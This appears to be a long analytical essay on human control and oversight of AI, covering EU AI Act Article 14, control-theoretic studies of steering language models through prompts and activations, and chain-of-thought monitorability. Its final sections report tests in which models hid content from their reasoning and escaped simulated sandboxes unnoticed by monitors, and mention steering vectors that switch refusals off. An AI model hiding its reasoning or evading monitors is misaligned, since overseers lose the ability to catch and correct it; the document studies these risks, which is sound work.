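Unlike the ISO/IEC state diagram, the account covers whether the model behaves as it should while it is "running". But somebody has to choose which reasons the model should track. The bank may want to avoid defaults and an applicant may want a fair hearing, and a model can track one of these aims at the expense of the other. The conditions also come in degrees, without a threshold at which control becomes meaningful.

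### Separating control from oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that laws and standards confuse control with oversight. By control they mean operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent failures. Oversight, in their sense, either takes place afterward or belongs to management and policy, and it detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid them. They add that oversight can prevent a failure only if some form of control is available to act on what it finds.

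Under this division, much of what Article 14 calls "human oversight" is control, including the stop button and the real-time override. A monthly review of refused loans is oversight. The bank needs both because the review can reveal a pattern that no officer would notice in a single application, but it comes too late to help last month's applicants.

Control and oversight also have their own prerequisites. Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge quickly enough. A fuel injector pump works too fast for human supervision, but engineers can write down the relevant conditions and enforce the limits automatically. Manheim and Homewood, citing Kalman, say that controllability depends on a known system and sufficient feedback. They consider it impossible, at least with current methods, to design controls that limit failures where the context keeps changing or nobody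 has limited what the system may do. Oversight needs people who understand the system well enough to recognize a failure.

They are especially critical of "human in the loop" arrangements in which a person only approves what the computer has already decided. They think such a person may be there "to check a box" in a system never built to respect human judgment. They don't reject the arrangement altogether, but they want a substantive argument that it works in the particular case.

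Whether a human check counts as control or oversight depends on what the system includes. In one of Manheim and Homewood's examples, a factory has an automated production line followed by a human quality check. The check is oversight of finished products if the system is only the line, but it is control if the system also includes the inspector, because it prevents bad products from leaving the factory. They accept this and leave the choice to management, provided that it documents how the supervision works. A regulator who adopts their terms would therefore have to define the boundary of the system first. For the loan model, the boundary should probably include the point at which money or a refusal letter leaves the bank, because errors become hard to undo at that point.

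### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues define control as people's ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states, much like a target set in control theory.

They don't adopt the engineering definitions because "not everything in the world is an engineered system", and a political party or a teacher can be in control without the physical means of intervention that those definitions assume. They also find the definitions from control theory and cybernetics too rigid for AI's social and economic effects, and object that existing definitions rarely explain why anyone wants the outcome in question.

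Even so, they keep much of the engineering concept of control. To be in control, a person or group must be able to set and change goals. It also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with disturbances, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. The goals of the parts must also fit the goals of the whole. The bank could lose control of its lending through lack of capacity alone. If an AI tool lets fraudsters send it 50,000 fake applications a day and the bank's staff can check only 500, it loses control even though every command to its own model still works.

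Chin and colleagues require that a goal not be a foregone conclusion, because an outcome that would happen anyway is no evidence of control. For example, people can reliably expect the sunrise but do not control it. This requirement excludes a system that halts by itself, which Kalman's 1960 definition and the ISO/IEC clause on target states do not exclude. An inspector could apply the same idea to a stop button by comparing what happens when someone presses it with what happens when nobody does.

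The other conditions are looser, because Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goals. They mention 95 percent uptime as a possible figure for equipment, but a bank could choose 60 percent for its stop command and call that reliable. Control is also relative to a person or group and to a level of goals. For example, the bank may fully control its profits while its applicants have less control over where they live.

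Chin and colleagues' definition and Article 14 can also lead to opposite conclusions. The definition does not require people to control the AI system itself, as long as they can still get what they care about. A bank that can't stop its model but can ignore it and process every loan by hand might be in control under this definition, while its supplier could be in breach of Article 14. A bank with a perfect stop button has lost control under the definition if it has dismissed everyone who knew how to assess a loan. This second case shows a weakness in a law that focuses on the system, although the duties on deployers partly address it.

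### Why lawmakers leave the wording open

Article 14 has to work for a loan model, a face recognition system and software inside regulated products. A five-second limit might be needlessly strict for a queue of loan applications and far too long for a machine near someone's hand. The Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", and the same approach suits the law itself. Any number in the Act would also be slow to correct, since the European Parliament and the Council had to pass an amending regulation even to change the dates.

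Some of the duties concern people's competence and authority, for which no rank test exists. A court can look at what an employee knew, what the employer allowed and what happened on the day. The European Commission notes in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission must also issue guidelines on the requirements that include Article 14. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published its own *Human oversight guideline*. Open wording lets these bodies adjust what the duties mean as they see more cases.

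Firms can meet the same legal or policy wording with very different powers to intervene. For example, two suppliers might each sell loan software that decides 600 applications an hour. With the first product, a stop command takes effect before the next application, and staff can withdraw any decision until the letter goes out that evening. With the second, a stop command takes effect only after the overnight batch of 4,800 applications is finished. Its letters go out automatically, and staff can reverse a refusal only after the customer complains.

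Both suppliers provide a manual, a monitoring screen, an override and a stop button, and both systems eventually halt and make no more decisions. Each supplier can therefore argue that it complies. But if someone notices a fault just after the batch begins, the first product may issue one more wrong decision and the second may issue nearly 4,800. An authority might well find the eight-hour delay disproportionate. The second supplier would reply that the bank can correct every refusal later. Until a standard or a court settles this, neither the bank nor its customers can be sure who is right.

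Lawmakers could keep the open wording and still make the two products comparable by requiring each supplier to publish its own figures. The most useful figures would be the longest delay between a stop command and the last decision, the share of planted errors that trained staff catch, and the time during which a decision can still be undone. The first supplier would have little trouble with such a rule, but the second would have to disclose that its system can take eight hours to stop.

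## Steering a language model through its prompts

A conversation with a language model is fairly easy to describe in terms of control theory. The state is the context, the text so far, which together with the model's fixed weights determines the probabilities of everything that follows. The model extends the context one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The input is whatever a user or the company running the model adds to the context. The output is the model's reply, or a measure of the reply such as its length or formality. Anyone who can read the whole context can observe the state directly, though companies often hide the part containing their instructions.

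In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) define this exactly. At each step, whoever controls the input either appends a token or lets the model append one. The output is the last few tokens. Unlike the state of the cart on its rail, the state here has no numbers to add or scale, and it grows with every step. The controller and the model also take turns, whereas a push on the cart acts at the same time as the cart's own motion. Bhargava and colleagues exclude the trivial solution in which the controller types the desired output. In their experiments, the model always picks its most likely token, which removes the randomness.

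### A proof about meanings and a test on single tokens

If a model picks tokens at random, almost any text has some chance of appearing after any prompt, so reachability alone means little. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) therefore call a model controllable only if a suitable prompt produces the target almost surely. To exclude gibberish, they limit targets to "meanings", groups of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent, and count a sentence as meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the Internet.

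Soatto and colleagues prove one necessary condition and one sufficient condition for a chatbot to be controllable. The sufficient condition is that, with the rest of the context fixed, each possible token at one particular position leads the model to a different next token, so that every token in the vocabulary can be produced. Ordinary text doesn't meet this condition, since many questions have the answer "yes". They accept that the map from sentences to sentences is not one-to-one, but postulate that the map from meanings to meanings effectively is.

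The conclusion that chatbots are controllable depends on this postulate. They call it "the most fragile element" of their analysis and consider it too expensive to test today. It is also hard to believe in simple cases. If the target reply is "yes", the postulate implies that "Is Paris in France?" and "Is seven an odd number?" mean the same thing, because both can lead to that reply. Their experiments examine a different assumption, that a language model can learn to rate whole sentences as people do.

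Bhargava and colleagues use a weaker definition of controllability that allows a fraction of cases to fail. Given a collection of pairs, each with a starting text and a target output, a model is k-ε controllable if, for all but a fraction ε of the pairs, some prompt of at most k tokens leads from the starting text to the target. Formal controllability would require ε to be zero over all possible pairs.

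"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" reports tests of models with 7 to 40 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 5,000 passages from Wikitext, a standard collection of text. Each test placed a prompt before a starting text of 8 to 32 tokens and tried to make the model produce a target token. When the target was the token that came next in the passage, prompts of up to 10 tokens reached it at least 97 percent of the time, so ε, the share of targets not reached, was at most 0.03. When the targets were the 75 tokens that the model itself considered most likely, prompts reached them at least 85 percent of the time. For Falcon-7b, one of the smaller models, prompts reached only 46 percent of targets drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking of tokens by likelihood.

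The 97 percent is the best-known of these results, but the 46 percent is probably the better measure of steering, because the word that actually follows a passage would often have been likely anyway. The gap between the figures also shows that a model's controllability can't be reported without stating which targets were used.

All three figures are lower bounds, since a search can fail even when a prompt that produces the target exists. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer, and a token's original rank hardly predicted how long the prompt had to be. An overseer therefore cannot assume that an output is out of reach just because it almost never appears in normal use.

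Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some outputs are unreachable, though only for a single attention layer, the part of the network where information passes between tokens. For each token, the layer computes a weighted average of contributions from all the tokens, some from the fixed text and some from the prompt. The prompt's part cannot exceed a constant times k, the number of prompt tokens. If the fixed text moves the result away from the target by more than that, no prompt of k tokens can correct it. The constant depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and how large the token vectors may be. Real models stack dozens of such layers with other computations in between, so the theorem does not yet limit what someone can get a chatbot to write.

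### Estimating the controllable set from samples

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what an inspector could use. Its toolkit, developed mainly at Apple, needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Each dialogue turn is one time step, and a "readout" turns each reply into a value, such as its number of characters. The reachable set of a starting text contains every value that some sequence of user inputs can produce after a given number of turns. The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from every starting text.

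Nobody can test every input, every starting text or every value of a continuous score. Cheng and colleagues loosen the definition in three places:

- They divide a continuous score into bins. A score from 0 to 1 with a tolerance of 0.1 gives 10 bins.
- They draw inputs at random from a distribution that the tester chooses, and ignore any bin that these inputs hit with a probability below p.
- They accept a bin if it is reachable, in this sense, from at least a share 1 − α of the starting texts. The accepted bins form the α-controllable set.

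The algorithm draws a starting text, runs m dialogues from it with randomly drawn inputs, and records which bins the outputs fall into. It repeats this for k starting texts (k no longer means prompt length) and keeps only the bins that appear in every record.

The first theorem gives m. If a bin has a probability of at least p, the chance that m independent samples all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below a chosen risk δ_R, the tester needs

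m ≥ log(δ_R/N) / log(1 − p)

and never fewer samples than bins. The formula assumes nothing about how the model works. In a check with 200 repetitions on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, the prescribed 104 samples met the guarantee, and about 40 would have been enough.

The second theorem gives k. A bin that fails the α condition appears in each accurate record with a probability below 1 − α, so it survives k records with a probability below (1 − α)^k. Cheng and colleagues require

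k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α)

where ε now limits how much the estimate may wrongly include and δ_C is the risk of exceeding that limit. The overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k, because the choice of starting texts and all k records have to turn out well.

For example, with 10 bins, p = 0.05, α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, the second formula gives 56.9, so the tester needs 57 starting texts. The table shows the results for different values of δ_R.

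| Risk per starting text (δ_R) | Samples per starting text | Dialogues in total | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 104 | 5,928 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 180 | 10,260 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 225 | 12,825 | 94% |

If the risk is 0.05 for each of the 57 starting texts, the chance that all 57 records are complete is 0.95^57, or about 5 percent, and the factor for δ_C lowers it slightly further. Reducing the risk per text to a fiftieth requires only 73 percent more dialogues, because the sample size grows logarithmically as the risk shrinks. The toolkit searches for the division of risk between the two steps that requires the fewest dialogues. By these formulas, the best division reaches 95 percent confidence with about 12,400 dialogues.

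The guarantee limits wrong inclusions but not wrong exclusions. Cheng and colleagues state in a footnote that their estimate has no false negatives, but this does not hold for the α-controllable set. A bin reachable from 95 percent of starting texts belongs in that set, since α allows 10 percent of exceptions. But the algorithm drops a bin as soon as one record lacks it, and the chance that 57 randomly drawn texts contain none of the exceptions is only about 5 percent. The algorithm may therefore return "not controllable" because of a few starting texts from which a bin cannot be reached.

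The threshold p matters even more for safety. A bin can fall below p even if some input reaches that bin every time, because the input is rare in the chosen distribution. If one prompt in a million produces a dangerous reply, the 10,260 dialogues in the example have about a 1 percent chance of including such a prompt. Bhargava and colleagues looked for any prompt that works, while GenCtrl measures what typical prompts do. GenCtrl's approach suits a company that wants to know whether its customers can get what they ask for, but it reveals little about what a determined attacker could do.

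Lowering p quickly increases the number of samples needed. In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues work through an example that tests whether prompts can bring a toxicity score into the range from 0 to 0.4, with eight bins, p = 0.001 and a risk of 0.05. They give the sample size as 2,204, but their formula gives 5,073. With 2,204 samples, the theorem would guarantee only about 12 percent confidence instead of 95 percent.

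### Reaching a value and getting the one requested

In the main experiment, the user asked for a "story" with a specific formality between 0 and 1, and another neural network scored the result. If the score was off, the model received an automatic message with the requested and actual values and an instruction to try again, for up to five turns. The starting texts were conversation openings written by a different language model. Without examples in the request, none of the three models tested (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) could reach the whole range, and all leaned toward formal text. With five examples, Qwen and Gemma covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 did not.

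The models' ranking changed with the task. The table gives the share of the requested range that was controllable after five turns with five examples in the request.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality of a text | below 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | below 0.8 | below 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Odd or even number | below 1 | 1 | below 1 |

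Qwen did perfectly on formality and on odd and even numbers but worst on word length, where it tended to use stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." A good result on one attribute is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same model and the same kind of prompt.

A model that can produce the full range of an attribute may still not give users the value they request. Cheng and colleagues use "calibration" for how closely results match requests, and measure it partly by the average gap between the two. Image saturation, the strength of the colors, is the clearest case. Two of the image generators they tested, FLUX-s and SDXL, could produce the whole range of saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. *GenCtrl* describes saturation as "not controllable" in its main text but calls these two models theoretically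 controllable in its appendix, which is a good reason to use separate terms for the two properties.

When asked for odd or even numbers, SmolLM3 was right most of the time on average, but the task was not controllable because the model failed to produce one of the two kinds from some starting texts. An average over users can hide a starting text from which a command fails, and for a stop command that failure would matter more than the average.

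Prompts controlled the number of objects in an image only roughly. The testers asked image generators for between 0 and 20 objects of 80 kinds on a white background. The best model, FLUX-s, generally drew more objects when asked for more, with correlations above 0.9, but its counts were typically off by about 3.5 objects.

Larger models did better. Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable share of the formality range kept growing with size. Calibration improved much less after the first few billion. Without examples, the 14-billion model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Random answers would miss by about 0.33, and the tolerance in the test was 0.1. (*GenCtrl* gives the length of these dialogues as five turns in one place and one turn in another.)

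Telling the model its error did not reliably help either. Qwen3-4B, asked for a text that was 25.65 percent formal, first scored 12.27 and then, after the correction, 25.24. But when asked for 96.31 percent, it repeatedly scored between 99.6 and 99.7. It answered "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", then replaced "at once" with "immediately" and later with "without delay", and finally returned to the first version. These answers were within the tolerance, but the feedback had no useful effect. In many other dialogues, the model overshot the target after a correction. A controller that reacts to errors needs at least a rough estimate of how strongly the system will respond, and feedback such as "too formal" provides little information about that.

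Cheng and colleagues state that each guarantee holds only for the chosen inputs, starting texts and readout. The models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the attributes were simple enough for a program to score. Harder attributes need more bins, and combining attributes multiplies the number of bins. Three attributes with 10 bins each give 1,000 combinations. If all are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.001, so p can be no higher. With δ_R = 0.001, the first formula then requires 13,809 samples per starting text, or nearly 790,000 dialogues for 57 texts. Cheng and colleagues suggest reducing the bins to two, safe and unsafe. This makes the test practical, but the difficulty is then in building a program that can tell safe replies from unsafe ones.

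### Steering through activations and weights

Prompts are only one kind of input. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from changes to the model's weights and from changes to its activations, the numbers passed between layers as the model runs.

The usual way to steer activations is to add a fixed list of numbers to them, called a steering vector. To make text more formal, for example, an engineer could record the average activations for formal and for informal prompts, subtract the informal average from the formal one, and add a multiple of the difference whenever the model writes. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such vectors shifted behavior steadily in one direction in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Adding too large a multiple can make the text less fluent,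 so this input has a limited range, like the bounded inputs of a physical system.

The method in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) adds feedback by computing the correction at each layer from the activations that arrive there. It treats each layer as a time step and the activations at the last token as the state. To compute the corrections, it uses a local linear approximation of the network, with matrices that differ from layer to layer. These matrices approximate the A and B of a linear control system for one pass through the layers, though nobody can write down an A and a B for a whole conversation.

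Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering a model's activations can put it into internal states that no prompt produces. A model accepts a finite number of prompts, so prompts can lead to only a finite number of internal states in a continuous space. If these states were whole numbers on a line and the steering vector added 0.37, the steered state would always fall between two states that prompts can reach. For realistic networks, the probability that a steered state exactly matches a reachable one is zero. Even if someone constructs a vector that makes one state match, the next one almost surely differs. In tests on three models with public weights, Mishra and colleagues found no prompts that reproduced the steered states.

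They conclude that an attack through activations does not prove that users could achieve the same by typing. This is a fair warning, but the theorem does not show that users can't achieve it. The theorem concerns exact internal states, whereas an attacker cares about the text. Many different internal states lead to the same next token, and a prompt may well come close enough to a steered state to produce the same reply. In control terms, an output can be reachable even if a particular state that produces it is not.

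Two internal states that produce the same reply now may still lead to different behavior later. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test for this. The model must track a position made up of a visible part and a hidden bit. Changing only the hidden bit gives a different position, and the task's rules determine where the next move leads from there, so experimenters can check whether the model follows those rules from the edited position.

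Changes to the weights act more slowly but last longer. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, describe a language model as several nested systems, which run over the tokens of a text, the layers of the network, the steps of writing a reply and the turns of an interaction. They regard retraining and corrections during use as feedback at different speeds, with training the slowest process. They think retraining alone is not enough, because nobody can list in advance all the situations a model will meet, so something also has to measure and correct its behavior while it runs. This seems right, but a correction during use also needs a reliable measurement of what is going wrong, and the formality experiments show how hard it can be to turn such a measurement into a useful correction.

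### What influence scores for Mamba measure

Mamba is a family of language models whose layers have nearly the same equations as the cart. Each layer updates a hidden state h with h(t) = Ah(t−1) + Bx(t), where x(t) represents the current token, and outputs Ch(t). Mamba's matrices change with each token, unlike the cart's, so the rank test for fixed matrices does not apply directly.

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, introduce the Gramian and the rank test but compute a simpler "influence score" for each token. The score adds up how strongly the token affects its own output and all later ones. If a layer's state is a single number, with A = 0.5 and B = C = 1, a token has an effect of 1 on its own output, 0.5 on the next and 0.25 on the one after that, so its score over those three steps is 1.75.

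Mabrok and Zafari applied the score to three Mamba models, one with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion. On reasoning prompts, the average score was 127 for the small model and 214 and 292 for the large ones. Late layers had 6 to 11 times the influence of early ones. Other findings are less certain because the abstract and the results section conflict. For example, recent tokens have the most influence according to the abstract, but in the results section the early tokens of the prompt have more.

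A system can have a high influence score without being controllable. If the frictionless cart whose input moves only its position has a position sensor, the input has a large and lasting effect on the output but can never change the velocity. The score adds up the sizes of effects regardless of direction, whereas the rank test depends on whether the directions are independent.

Related work estimates Gramians for such models, mostly to explain or shrink them. *X-VMamba* (2025), on image models, uses an exact formula that requires each component of the state to evolve separately. For a trained Mamba-2 model, *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (2026) states that no closed formula exists and estimates the Gramians from 4,096 tokens of sample text. *GHOST* (2026) similarly measures how much the hidden state varies on real data. These estimates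 show which parts of the state ordinary text moves, which can help an engineer decide what to delete. However, an unusual prompt may still move parts that ordinary text does not.

### Controllable by whom

Bhargava and Cheng and their colleagues define an output as reachable if some input produces it, whoever supplies that input. An attacker who can write prompts can therefore reach any output that a company can reach through the prompt. A higher score on a test of reachability may mean that a company can steer its chatbot better, that strangers can, or both.

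Soatto and colleagues treat the user as a possible adversary who tries to bring the chatbot into a "toxic" state in as few turns as possible, and they give the designer a second input. The next state depends on the current state, what the user writes (u) and what the designer adds (v). The designer chooses v to delay the adversary as long as possible while changing harmless conversations as little as possible. Soatto and colleagues do not expect anyone to be able to compute the best v for today's chatbots without strong simplifications.

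A controllability test in which only one party acts is not enough, as a small example shows. Suppose a single number measures how close a bank's chatbot is to promising a customer a loan, and the chatbot makes the promise when the number reaches 10. In each turn, the customer can move the number by up to 3 in either direction, and the bank's software can then move it by up to 2. If the customer does nothing, the software can bring the number to any value, so the system passes the test for formal controllability. But if the number starts at zero, a persistent customer can raise it by a net 1 per turn and get the promise in the eighth turn, with a move from 7 to 10. If the software could move the number by up to 4, it could undo every move and still bring the number back toward zero. Both versions pass the one-party test. To tell them apart, a test has to treat the customer's input as a disturbance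 and compare how far the software and the customer can each move the number.

Such mistakes can be costly even when nobody is attacking the system. Amo Alonso and Pavone mention a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable because its chatbot had misstated a fare policy.

Oversight therefore requires the overseer's inputs to have more influence than everyone else's, and prompts alone do little to ensure this. Bhargava and colleagues define the system so that a token joins the context in the same way no matter who chose it. A company can put instructions at the start of the context and mark them as its own, but the mark works only to the extent that training has made the model give marked instructions priority. The company also has to write those instructions before it knows what users will type, so one fixed v has to work against every u.

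Software that checks messages and replies during the conversation has the easier task because it acts after the user, but it has to recognize what to block. Soatto and colleagues compare a classifier trained on both toxic and harmless text with one trained only on harmless text, and argue that an adversary needs at least as many turns to defeat the first classifier. They warn that even with the first classifier, the boundary between toxic and harmless text is blurred and a filter may act too late.

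Access to activations and weights creates a stronger asymmetry between developer and user, as long as only the developer has it, because a user who can only type cannot add a steering vector or retrain the model. But the same tools work for an attacker who has the weights. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single steering vector switched a chatbot's refusals on or off, and Amo Alonso and Pavone note that small changes to the weights can undo safety training. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can steer or retrain their own copy, and the developer has no input left that could override those changes.

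## Inferring what a model is doing from what it shows

Anyone who wants to correct a model while it runs needs a way of telling what it is doing. For the cart, the rank test for observability settled which sensors were good enough. A language model has no such test, but at first its prospects look better, because its state is a text that somebody can read. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, examined when an observer can work out that state from the model's output. (The title alludes to a dictionary definition of feelings as self-contained experiences. They use it partly in jest and do not suggest that models are sentient.)

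### Reconstructing the text window

Liu and colleagues treat the state as a window of the last c tokens. At each step, the model picks a new token, adds it to the end of the window and drops the oldest one. The observer sees the new tokens but not the window's initial text.

An observer starts out knowing none of the tokens in a three-token window. If the first output is "the", the window holds two unknown tokens followed by "the". After two more outputs, "loan" and "is", it holds "the loan is". In general, t outputs reveal the last t tokens, so the observer knows the whole of a c-token window after c outputs. The proof does not depend on how the network works, because by then the window contains only copies of tokens the observer has already seen.

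An observer can know the present window without knowing the original one, because two starting texts can lead to the same continuation, and no amount of output will then distinguish them. Liu and colleagues therefore call the model "reconstructible", and reserve "observable" for cases in which the output also determines the starting text, or at least its meaning. For a company that keeps complete transcripts, the model automatically has both properties.

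The theorem rests on a fact that is useful even to such a company, which already has the text. A model of this kind carries nothing from one step to the next except the text, so anyone with the text and the weights can recompute its activations. This changes if the model feeds a list of numbers back to itself instead of a chosen token. Liu and colleagues prove that some models built this way are neither observable nor reconstructible, even if the observer only wants to recover meanings.

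### When part of the text is hidden

Most chatbots start from a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's text and often keeps secret. Liu and colleagues tested whether users could identify such a prompt from the replies of two models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. They combined user prompts from a standard collection of sentences with 100 different system prompts, each only one token long. The models always chose the most likely next token, and the researchers compared texts of up to 100 tokens.

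Many system prompts led to exactly the same text, so the user could not tell them apart. Liu and colleagues also tried hidden prompts that were averages of ten random tokens rather than words, and a hidden memory that stored the model's top-ranked tokens from the previous step. The user had to work out how many tokens the memory stored, from 1 to 20. The table shows the size of the largest group of hidden settings that produced identical text.

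| What the user cannot see | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A system prompt of one token | 35% | 20% |
| A system prompt that is not a word | 70% | 15% |
| The size of a hidden memory | 80% | 30% |

These percentages don't apply to current products, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and LLaMA-2 from 2023, and a real system prompt may run to hundreds of words. Some of the overlap is also probably harmless. If a conversation gets the same reply whether "the" or "a" comes before it, a user loses little by not knowing which one was there.

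A hidden prompt matters more when its effect comes late. Liu and colleagues constructed one for LLaMA-2-7B and asked the model about the dangers of language models. The model began with the same first sentence as in its ordinary answer, then directed the reader to an outside link in the second. Until then, a user could not tell the conversation from a normal one.

Users can learn more by choosing their questions well. In a test on GPT-2 with 1,000 possible system prompts, an optimized user prompt reduced the largest group to 1 percent, or about ten prompts. The bank operator does something similar when sending commands to find out which mode the loan software is in. Whether a model is observable also depends on who is observing, since the company that wrote the system prompt can look it up.

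### The facts an overseer needs

Suppose a bank gives an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, a day to rewrite part of the bank's loan software. The overseer has everything, including the system prompt and the full transcript of 200,000 tokens. Mathematically, the model's state is fully known, but the bank's staff still don't know whether the new code will refuse loans to more people from one district, why the agent chose that design, or what it will do tomorrow if given a different task.

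Predicting what the cart will do from its state takes one line of arithmetic, but the only general way to predict a language model's output is to run the model, which gives the probabilities of the next token for one particular context. Future contexts will include messages and error reports that don't exist yet. A transcript may also include a reason for a decision but omit the one that actually produced it.

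An overseer usually wants answers to a few specific questions rather than the whole state. The corresponding property in control theory is functional observability. Let z = Fx be the quantity of interest, where x is the state and F picks out a combination of its variables. *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability* (2024) defines a system as functionally observable if the inputs and outputs over some finite time determine the starting value of z, whatever the unknown starting state was.

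The test is a small change to the one for ordinary observability. According to *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022), every row of F must be a linear combination of the rows of the observability matrix. For the cart with only a speedometer, both rows of that matrix are [0 1]. The cart passes if the overseer wants the velocity (F = [0 1]) but fails if the overseer wants the position (F = [1 0]). A speedometer is therefore enough for enforcing a speed limit. Ordinary observability is the special case in which F picks out the whole state.

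The idea also works without matrices. *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (2025) requires only that two different values of z never produce the same output record. *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems* (2023) likewise allows a nonlinear system to be functionally observable when its full state is not observable. For the bank's agent, z could be the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent is working on something nobody authorized.

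When the overseer has a complete transcript and the weights, the formal test for functional observability is too easy to pass. Any quantity z that depends only on the text and the weights counts as functionally observable, even if the overseer doesn't know how to compute it. A useful criterion would have to test whether a monitor with limited time and access gets z right often enough.

AI researchers call something close to this "monitorability". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses the word in two slightly different ways. *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines it as the extent to which monitors can catch a system behaving badly. The second meaning is narrower and easier to test, because testers need only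 collect examples of bad behavior and count how many the monitor finds.

### Visible reasoning as a sensor

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. This text, the chain of thought, is the most convenient evidence an overseer has, because a person or another model can read it. It is useful mainly because models used to need it to solve hard problems. A model that has to write down its working to succeed will reveal much of what it is doing.

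*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures of how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that the answer required. Both are measured on difficult tasks that the model solves. They don't establish that the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, and they aren't designed to detect a model that writes misleading steps on purpose.

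In December 2026 AISI published results from its pre-release tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

In one experiment, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. Difficulty was the time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested earlier could solve only problems of about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates, and mathematics may not represent other work. Still, a person can do a good deal of planning in 40 minutes, and a model doing comparable planning would not have to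 write any of it down.

In another experiment, AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. Length would help the overseer because a longer text gives the model more chances to slip. If a model has a 10 percent chance of a slip in every 1,000 words, it has only about a 4 percent chance of getting through 30,000 words without one. AISI tested only models that had explicit instructions to leave things out, so the experiment measured their ability to do this, not how often they do it.

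This ability seems to have grown quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported success rates of 0.1 to 15.4 percent, depending on the model, and treated these low figures as reassuring. The two sets of tests are not directly comparable, but the low figures were reassuring only for as long as models remained this limited.

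A third AISI experiment used simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can do, and a monitor with access to the model's actions but not its reasoning. When they tried to escape, recent models got out unnoticed clearly more often than earlier ones. This comparison excludes the many runs in which a model refused to try, and at least one of the models was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor still caught almost all the attempts that needed the most complicated steps. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, particularly where bad behavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

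### A sensor that training can change

In the cart's equations, the matrix A describes the cart and C describes its sensor, the speedometer. An engineer can repair the cart without affecting the speedometer. In a language model, the same weights produce both the behavior and the text the overseer reads, so any training that changes the model can unintentionally change the sensor too.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines which parts of training affect how well a model can be monitored through its visible reasoning. It uses two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model performs without visible reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning shows. Performance without visible reasoning improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text,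 so a model that gives each actual next token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. Lowering it is the main aim of the first and largest stage of training. Control over visible reasoning can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

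If that is right, the loss of the sensor is largely a by-product of ordinary progress. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link between perplexity and monitorability, and wants every leading company to publish how the two are related in its own models.

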